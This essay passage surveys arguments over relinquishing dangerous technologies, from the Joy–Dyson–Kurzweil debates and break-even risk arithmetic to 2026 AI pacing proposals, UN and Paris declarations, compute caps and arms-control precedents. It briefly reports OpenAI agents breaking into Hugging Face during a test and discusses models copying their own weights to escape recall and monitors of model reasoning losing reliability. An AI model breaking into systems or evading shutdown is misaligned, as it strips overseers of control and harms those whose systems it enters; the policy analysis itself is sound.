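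Joy proposed that scientists and company leaders vow not to work on weapons of mass destruction, that an international body publicly examine the dangers of new technology, and that companies face stricter liability, which they would have to insure against. He also proposed international control of knowledge too dangerous for the market, and relinquishment of knowledge so dangerous that nobody should ever have it. Dyson strongly disagreed with these last two proposals, which he called censorship of scientific inquiry.

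Dyson modeled his argument on *Areopagitica*, the speech against the licensing of books that the poet John Milton addressed to the English Parliament in 1644. Parliament had good reason to be afraid, because religious disputes were killing many people at the time. Milton admitted that books could be as dangerous as the dragon's teeth of myth, which grew into armed men. But he thought the state should punish a harmful book only after it had appeared, because the same freedom produces both good and evil. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

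Dyson's comparison is weakest on the point he relied on most, punishment after the fact. He called "thereafter" the important word in Milton's statement, but this approach works only if the damage is limited and somebody survives to punish those responsible. Dyson argued that the dangers of the 1640s were equally irreversible, but England recovered from its civil war, which would be impossible after human extinction.

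Dyson accepted some limits set in advance. He praised the biologists who stopped their gene-splicing experiments for ten months in the 1970s and then banned the most dangerous ones, before anyone had been harmed. He objected mainly to outside authorities imposing limits on science. By 2003 Joy was also saying that scientists should police themselves, so the two men's views were closer than their debate suggested.

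Dyson's objection applies much more to some current proposals than to others. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid the publication of research on more efficient AI methods, which is the kind of rule he opposed. A limit on the size of data centres would leave people free to publish, although the surveillance used to enforce it could threaten liberty.

### Disarming the careful

Kurzweil warned in 2000 that a ban on a broad field would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". More wrote that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament", and concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to have defences ready. Kurzweil (2023) used the same reasoning when he declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, writing in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* that those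 who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not.

Hughes used biological weapons as an example. After the United States gave them up, the Soviet Union and several other countries that had signed the 1972 treaty against them secretly expanded their programmes. He argued that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also have stopped research on vaccines and detectors. But the United States gave up only the weapons and continued medical research, and Hughes credited its later research with giving it the means to respond to an attack. His example counts against giving up a whole field, but it gives some support to giving up only the dangerous part.

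The argument is harder to apply to superintelligence. A vaccine protects the country that makes it, but a careful company's superintelligence protects people only if the company can control it. The world therefore loses little when careful companies stop, unless they are much better than reckless ones at keeping control. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody knows how to control such a system, and if they are right, a company's care makes little difference.

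### Yudkowsky's example and the break-even rule

On 30 April 2001, Yudkowsky used numbers to make the disarmament argument in a mailing-list discussion about AI. Eugene Leitl had compared AI developers to parents who let their children play Russian roulette, and asked them to "just hold the horses until we're ready". In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that nobody could remove existential risk entirely, so people should choose whatever minimized it.

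Yudkowsky supposed that going ahead carried a 20 per cent risk. He also supposed that relinquishment had a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 60 per cent, because rogue factions would then build AI or nanotechnology in secret. The risk under relinquishment is then 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 per cent, nearly three times the risk of going ahead. He thought that Joy preferred relinquishment because Joy saw a 20 per cent risk and a 60 per cent risk as the same total disaster.

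His example is one case of a general rule. Let *r*₀ be the risk if development goes on, *r*ₛ the risk if relinquishment holds, and *r*_f the risk if people try it and it fails. If it holds with probability *p*, the total risk of trying is *p* × *r*ₛ + (1 − *p*) × *r*_f. Provided that failure is worse than success, this is smaller than *r*₀ when

*p* > (*r*_f − *r*₀)/(*r*_f − *r*ₛ)

With Yudkowsky's risks, this fraction is 40/60, so relinquishment is safer only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of holding. If the risk of going ahead were 50 per cent and the other risks stayed the same, the fraction would be 10/60, and relinquishment would be safer if its chance of holding were above one in six.

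| Assumption | Risk if development goes on | Risk if the ban holds | Risk if the ban fails | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's example | 20% | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Going ahead is more dangerous | 50% | 0% | 60% | 17% |
| Other dangers remain under a ban | 20% | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| A failed ban does little harm | 20% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| A failed ban does no harm | 20% | 0% | 20% | Anything above zero |

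Joy could disagree with Yudkowsky without being muddled about risk. He had cited Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent or more, and if going ahead carries a 30 per cent risk, the required chance of a ban holding falls to one half. Joy also never agreed that a ban had only a 1 per cent chance of holding. If the chance were that small, Yudkowsky would be right unless going ahead carried a risk above 59.4 per cent.

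The two sides dispute all four numbers. Max More put the chance of global relinquishment holding at practically zero. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little and might bring eternal life, and accused both men of choosing assumptions that favored their conclusions. Even if More's estimate is right, it rules out relinquishment only if a failed attempt is worse than no attempt.

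A successful ban would still leave some risk. Hughes pointed to natural plagues and asteroids, which better technology might stop, and thought that renunciation might be the more dangerous course over several decades. Yudkowsky wanted safe AI to come before nanotechnology because he expected AI to help more with nanotechnology than nanotechnology would help with AI. A ban on AI alone would leave people to face nanotechnology without that help.

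The harm done by a failed ban probably matters most, and Yudkowsky assumed it would add 40 percentage points to the risk. The argument about rogue factions was stronger for a technology that small groups could build than for systems that need enormous data centres. But Bostrom listed several other ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt their armed forces, which would move the work to people with less oversight and more interest in destruction. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. A pause might also come too early, seem pointless, and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. All of these could happen, but Bostrom did not estimate how likely they are, and a ban's designers could reduce some of the risks, for instance by not exempting armed forces.

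Opinions have changed most on the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky, who now calls for a ban himself, thinks the risk is close to 100 per cent. If he is right, a failed ban can hardly make things worse, so even a small chance of success justifies trying.

### What supporters of a ban can answer

Supporters can say that a ban would only delay the benefits. The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting its ban, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. This is a good answer for humanity as a whole, but people who die during the ban would lose the benefits. Bostrom also worries that the delay might never end, because the people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick. They would gain from waiting another few decades, and their successors would then be in the same position.

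Another answer is that narrower AI can supply many of the benefits, as Casar expects in medicine. In *the rise of ai beware binary thinking*, David Wood (2023), a futurist who largely shares More's hopes for technology, made the related objection that More's 2023 article on AI risk seemed to leave only two options, stopping advanced AI or hurrying to get its benefits.

Bostrom's own model strengthens this answer. He calculated that if people became confident that they could cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years without AGI, it might be best to wait 50 years before launching AGI. Most people now alive could then expect to see the launch, and safety research would have decades to reduce the risk. Much of the case for hurrying therefore disappears if narrow AI can slow ageing, but most of it remains if narrow AI can only find better drugs for particular diseases, and nobody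 yet knows which is more likely.

Finally, a ban may be worth having even if it fails. Dyson, who opposed relinquishing knowledge, wrote that the world was "far better off" with the 1972 treaty even though the Soviet Union had violated it on a large scale. Without the treaty, countries would have no legal ground to complain or act when they discovered a weapons programme. His judgement suggests that a broken agreement can do little harm, or even net good, in which case the rule would require no minimum chance of success.

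A failed ban on AI might also give safety researchers more time, but the value of that time would depend on what they did with it. If they cut a 50 per cent risk by a tenth of its remaining level each year, it would fall to about 17 per cent after ten years. If they cut it by only 1 per cent a year, it would still be about 45 per cent. Bostrom's argument for a late pause implies that slower progress is more likely if the ban also keeps researchers from studying the systems they are trying to make safe.

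### What the rule leaves out

The break-even rule compares only the chances of catastrophe, so it treats a ban as either holding or failing and ignores the harm of delay. It would favour a ten-year ban that reduced the risk of extinction from 20 per cent to 15 per cent. But at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during those ten years. If superintelligence could have saved all of them, the ban would lose more existing lives than the 400 million or so (5 per cent of eight billion) it would save on average. Someone who also counts future generations would reach the opposite conclusion, since in Bostrom's 2003 calculation a reduction in risk of five percentage points is worth a delay of more than 50 million years.

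Existing people do not all have the same interests either. Bostrom pointed out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. By his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year and each person's chance of death is constant, someone with five years left to live would do best with a launch once the risk was down to about 65 per cent, and someone with 60 years left would do best to wait until it was about 13 per cent. Bostrom considered giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, and concluded that this would usually favour an earlier launch.

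The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that people also care about things that life expectancy cannot measure. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he argued that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find even 1 per cent absurd. He acknowledged that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, although its main comparison is with surgery, where the patient normally decides. Surgical patients risk only their own lives, while a company that launched superintelligence would be taking the risk for everyone, including people who would rather wait.

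## The position that only the most dangerous parts should be limited

A society that gave up only a few dangerous designs would keep its cancer research and its careful laboratories, so many of the objections to relinquishment would not apply. Kurzweil proposed this in 2000, and by late 2026 some governments and the heads of most leading AI companies supported similar limits on AI. It is hard to find limits narrow enough to keep the benefits but wide enough to prevent a catastrophe.

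### Kurzweil's two examples

Kurzweil wanted "relinquishment at the right level", and both of his examples were rules about self-replication in nanotechnology.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed an ethical guideline that nanotechnologists should not build physical machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. They could still build a replicator that depends on an artificial chemical supplied in a laboratory tank, since it could not keep copying itself if it escaped. Industry would give up very little by following the guideline, because it has no use for machines that can copy themselves in nature. But the guideline affects only people who are willing to follow it, so it might prevent a careless release of grey goo but not a deliberate one.

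Kurzweil's other example was a ban on replicators that contain their own copying instructions. Ralph Merkle had designed an alternative, the "broadcast architecture". A replicator normally carries a complete plan of itself and passes it on to each copy. Merkle's machines would instead have to get the plan from a secure central server. If they escaped, the operator could stop them from multiplying by ending the transmission, but the existing machines would remain.

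The broadcast architecture cannot work for living organisms, because a cell contains its own genome and copies it when it divides. A virus also carries its own genome, so there is no server to switch off. Kurzweil concluded that nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect, although he expected nanomachines to be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein. He also thought that engineers might eventually replace the DNA inside living things with codes supplied by nanotechnology, which would make the broadcast architecture possible in biology. That would help with organisms whose designers wanted to keep control of them, but not with smallpox or anything a terrorist designed, which would still carry their own DNA.

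A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch it off, much as the operator of Merkle's server could. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and nobody can recall it. Kurzweil's reasoning suggests that companies should keep the most dangerous models on their own servers. This is less secure than Merkle's design, though, because a model that broke into other computers might copy its weights to them, whereas Merkle's machines would not contain their own plans.

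Kurzweil did not expect such rules to be enough. He also wanted regulators, defences specific to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, which he admitted would conflict with privacy. He cited computer viruses as evidence that this mixture could work. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but he estimated that the damage was well below 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and he argued that this made the example stronger, because people would respond much more intensely to something lethal. But programmers improved their defences by studying many attacks that did limited damage, and people could not learn this way if the first attack killed everyone.

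### Joy and Kurzweil on the 1918 flu

Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and its full genome was online. In October 2005, Joy and Kurzweil's *New York Times* article *Recipe for Destruction* condemned the genome's publication. Hughes, who called this a rare point of agreement between them, quotes their demand for international agreements among scientific organisations "to limit such publications". They also asked for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

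Both men had changed their positions. Kurzweil's examples in 2000 of what to limit had been machines, and he was now willing to restrict information as well. Joy had argued that defences would come too late or be dangerous themselves, but he was now asking for a very large investment in them. He also objected to the publication of a particular genome, a much narrower restriction than any his critics had accused him of wanting.

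The episode also shows how hard it is to set fine-grained limits, even on a single file. Researchers could use the genome to find out why the virus had been so deadly, which might help them prepare for another pandemic. Joy and Kurzweil thought the danger of publishing it outweighed this benefit. Reasonable people could disagree, but nobody can withdraw a sequence once others have copied it.

### Regulation in place of bans

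Hughes thought that bans would never happen. He argued that governments had never managed to prohibit a whole technology that also had peaceful uses, and that the little progress they had made came from agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency promotes the safety of nuclear power and investigates countries that may be using it as a cover for weapons. Hughes wanted transnational agencies to do something similar for biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He welcomed professional codes of ethics, but mainly as a way to gain time until such agencies existed.

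Much of his proposal concerned detection. Satellites would look for the heat of runaway nanomachines, as Freitas had suggested, and the World Health Organization's outbreak network would look for new diseases. He also cited the biologist George Church's plan for controlling machines that manufacture DNA. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it not to make dangerous sequences, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority. This would build fine-grained relinquishment into the hardware, since a laboratory could order almost any DNA except the few sequences that could start a plague.

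Hughes's plan would require nearly as much from governments as a ban would. He wrote that monitoring the new technologies would have to be more invasive than monitoring nuclear power, yet neither the United States nor Russia had accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections even of nuclear facilities. He admitted that calling for powerful transnational agencies might sound as quixotic as calling for abolition.

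His plan has one advantage over a ban because it can offer something in return. Hughes noted that developing countries had insisted that the treaty against biological weapons also help them acquire peaceful biotechnology. Sam Altman proposed a similar bargain for AI in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set safety standards and make the technology available to nations and companies that followed them. This gives governments that fear exclusion from AI a reason to join, but much less reason to governments that expect to lead anyway, which are the ones that matter most.

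Hughes expected AI to be the hardest technology to monitor because he thought the idea of a research "facility" was irrelevant to it. The largest models are now trained in data centres, so he was partly wrong.

### Getting the defence first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which aims to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

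A small change in timing can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that individuals will be able to make a plague at home in ten years, and that a good general defence will take 15. The world would be exposed for five years, and at a 4 per cent chance of a release each year, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. If governments delayed that ability by two years and brought the defence forward by two, there would be one year of exposure and a 4 per cent risk. Nobody would have to give up anything permanently, so the argument that no ban can last for ever largely does not apply to this policy.

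Companies may not develop defences on their own. Hughes pointed out that drug companies had shown little interest in a US programme to buy treatments for biological weapons, because their main customers would be governments stockpiling them. He wanted a tax on companies that profit from dangerous technologies, to pay for safer designs and countermeasures.

The policy assumes that people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, which is particularly hard with AI. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had safety standards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he thought existing safeguards might fail on future models, and that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Yet OpenAI's plan for better safeguards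 centres on building an automated AI researcher. A system that can do safety research can probably also do research on more powerful AI, so OpenAI's main protective technology is also one of the most feared.

### Societies that adapt

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid argued that Joy had extrapolated from the technology without accounting for society. They said that governments, courts, markets and social movements redirect technologies as they spread. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until public opposition slowed it.

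This is a good criticism of anyone who predicts a disaster by extending a curve. But it is a rather odd argument against relinquishment, because the adaptation in their example consisted largely of people refusing the technology. Joy's essay was itself an attempt to provoke such a reaction. Adaptation also takes time, and many people could argue about modified crops for years because the crops spread one season and one field at a time.

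Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), placing themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions, and regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

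Their argument works best for harms that depend on adoption. An employer has to reorganise its business before AI can replace its staff, which gives governments time to react. The argument works less well for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because that happened during a test and did not depend on customers adopting anything. Better computer security would still have helped, so resilience is worth paying for on almost any view of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan can leave open whether it would be enough against a superintelligence because they do not assume that one is coming.

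### Pacing instead of pausing

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

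In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development goes, speeding up when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slowing down when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He also complains that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that will never arrive and opponents can attack plans nobody has made.

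On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. According to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly agreed by that night, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier.

This public agreement led chatbot subscribers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed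 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Whatever the courts decide, the suit gives companies another reason to prefer a slowdown that governments impose, because obeying a law carries much less legal risk than agreeing with a rival to produce less.

### The United Nations in September 2026

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said in mid-September that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was preparing to discuss AI at the General Assembly.

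On 21 September Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched an appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not say what the states should be able to do once convened.

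Twenty-two leaders first signed the declaration, but they represented only 20 countries and the European Commission, because two of them were Finnish. People often describe it as a declaration by 22 countries. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

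The next day António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address as Secretary-General (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Trump told the same assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar published their bill for a permanent ban, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that rival countries had cooperated before when a powerful new technology appeared. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". The United States and China still disagreed over whether AI needed global guardrails or should be left largely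 to the market.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced firmer promises. Nine governments, including Britain, Japan and France, signed a declaration with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies promised to disclose known risks and to install shutdown mechanisms for models within their control, even during training and internal use. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

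The declaration sets no shared limit on risk and no agreed speed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. A shutdown switch is useful when somebody notices a problem and wants to press it, but not when a company keeps going because its competitors do.

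### A limit on research computing

One of the most concrete pacing plans came from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its computing used for such research from 64 to 19 per cent. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The company would still sell its products, probably to more people.

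Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of AI improving AI, by about a year. They call this delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the extra year to set up something more durable.

A fixed percentage would also allow more research computing as companies grew. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent reduces research computing by a factor of about four, but a company whose total computing power doubled every year would be back to its original amount of research computing in about two years. A cap meant to hold research at a particular speed therefore has to tighten over time.

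### Whether a slower race is enough

Supporters of stronger measures object that none of these limits stops companies from competing to build the most capable system. They argue that even if companies test their models, report incidents and install shutdown switches, this competition will still lead to superintelligence, perhaps a little later.

Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, calls it a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He says the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down enough by itself without being overtaken. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try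 very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

Amodei answers that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. As with the companies' earlier promises, Anthropic itself would decide when to stop.

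The two men agree more than they seem to. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, which is a kind of pacing. They disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 20 per cent today. If research halves the risk every year, it falls to 1 per cent in a little over four years, but if research cuts it by a tenth every year, that takes about 28 years. A one-year delay reduces the risk to 10 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second. Pacing within the American lead is therefore sensible for an optimist about safety research, but much too little for a pessimist.

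People who favour limited measures can also reply that these would help prepare for a stricter agreement. Auditors who can check a company's computing figures could later check compliance with a cap on computing, and governments that already share incident reports would find it easier to agree on when to stop. This is a good reason to start with modest limits, provided that governments later adopt stricter ones. The Paris signatories did not commit to doing so.

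Some proposals would slow the race itself. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing at the UN but wanted licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement. Amodei now wants a similar limit on self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, his principles for legislation include embedding outside evaluators in the companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a speed limit would be close to what Kurzweil meant by fine-grained relinquishment, because it would give up one dangerous process while the rest of the field continued. It would require a way to measure how much of the research AI is doing, and a threshold that China would also accept.

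## Whether technologies have been given up before

A speed limit on AI research would require the United States and China, as rivals, to hold back from something they both badly want. Critics of relinquishment doubt that rivals have ever done this. Joy thought they had, and called the American decision to give up biological weapons "a shining example of relinquishment". The example is less clear-cut than he suggested, though it may still be the best one.

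### The American decision of 1969

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years on an offensive biological weapons programme that had only just begun to work. On 25 November President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons". According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, he extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile. This was fine-grained relinquishment, because the country kept its research on defences.

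Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Joy's explanation was that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so terrorists and hostile states could benefit from any country's work on them. The official reasons included the weapons' unpredictability. The United States also gave up fairly little, because it had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable deterrent.

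In 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. It came into force in 1975 without a system of inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*), but the Soviet Union had a veto there. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight.

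### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders made the opposite decision at almost the same time, between 1969 and 1971 according to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. They wanted to use genetic engineering, then new, to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. Work began in about 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the convention. One set of projects, codenamed Ferment, covered weapons against people, and another, Ekology, covered weapons against animals and plants.

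Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities in the programme and a further complex of nearly 50 institutes and factories. The complex worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two civilian ministries and Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. One clue reached outsiders in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. But the full scale became known only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied it. Zilinskas thinks parts of the programme survive. The Russian government says it does nothing illegal, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*.

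Zilinskas gives several reasons for the Soviet decision, including fear of rivals. Another was that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists who wanted genetic engineering in their own laboratories found they could get it by offering the army weapons.

An American deception campaign may also have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States never really gave up biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the campaign, which falsely implied in the late 1960s that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Inspections might have both corrected the Soviet belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

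### What the episode proves

Joy can fairly claim that a superpower gave up a weapon that worked, did so without waiting for its rival, and did not take it up again even after learning that the rival had cheated. The convention also seems to have changed what states are willing to be seen doing. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) wrote that only Syria had recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. He concluded that the convention had probably greatly reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs, but acknowledged that nobody can know what states would have built without it.

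Joy's critics can say that the American example did not persuade the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to persuade. For nearly two decades, the Soviet Union hid dozens of institutes behind a civilian industry that used much the same equipment, the situation in which Joy expected verification to be hardest. The weapons were also unusually easy to give up. Trager calls the biological and chemical bans easier cases because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons.

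The American decision is therefore good evidence that a state will give up something it does not need much, and the Soviet decision is good evidence that a rival will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Neither government thought the weapons it was giving up would decide a war.

In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), partly to protect commercial secrets and its own defensive research, but the United States remained in the convention. Hughes, who used this history to argue that bans do not work, wrongly writes that the administration "withdrew the United States from the BWC". The episode is therefore a warning about verification, and a much weaker one about bans in general.

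### Other weapons

The Baruch Plan was the main attempt to stop a weapon widely considered decisive. In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control the raw materials for atomic bombs and hold a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Joy described the American report behind the plan as a form of relinquishment, because nations would have handed that work to the agency.

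Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss why the plan failed. Early support faded as the Cold War began, governments worried about sovereignty, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. Hatz also reports the more hopeful finding that between 1944 and 1951 statesmen seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

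The later Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was more modest. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and prohibited the other signatories from acquiring them. Many people had expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, and there are nine, which is a great success by most standards. One explanation in Hatz's review is that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. But a ban on superintelligence would have to meet Yudkowsky's standard for "catalytic" technologies, under which one builder is enough to defeat it. By that standard, each of the nine nuclear states counts as a failure to control nuclear weapons.

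Chemical weapons are a better precedent than people tend to think, because gas is useful in battle. Scharre and Lamberth note that even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and shoot. An 1899 declaration banned gas-filled shells, but Germany got around it in the First World War by releasing gas from canisters. In the Second World War the major powers had gas but mostly did not use it on the battlefield, though Germany used it to murder people who could not retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation did more than law to restrain the major powers.

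The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention went further by banning possession and providing for inspections, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. The ban has held in most countries most of the time, but there have been serious violations. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons against its own people, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops.

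During the Cold War, the superpowers also agreed to limit missiles and missile defences, weapons that both valued highly. These treaties had only two parties, and each could watch the other by satellite. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences after 30 years and from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after 32. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

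### Scientists who stopped

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. A draft treaty from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research.

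The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is good evidence that scientists can pause research voluntarily, at least for less than a year in a small field whose leading members know one another. The scientists did not give up genetic engineering, and by 1982 a company was selling insulin made with it. The Soviet army was meanwhile secretly funding work on the same techniques, so the pause did not cover every laboratory.

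Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. The UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. In the 29 years since Dolly was announced, no one has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Weak demand may explain this more than law does, since cloning often fails and infertile couples have other treatments.

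Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 Berg was one of 18 scientists who called for a global moratorium, and in May 2025 three organisations that work on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year one. In the same year American start-ups began raising money to study embryo editing. One researcher broke the restraint, but as far as is publicly known nobody has followed him. The restraint has not yet been tested by a technique that is safe and that parents want.

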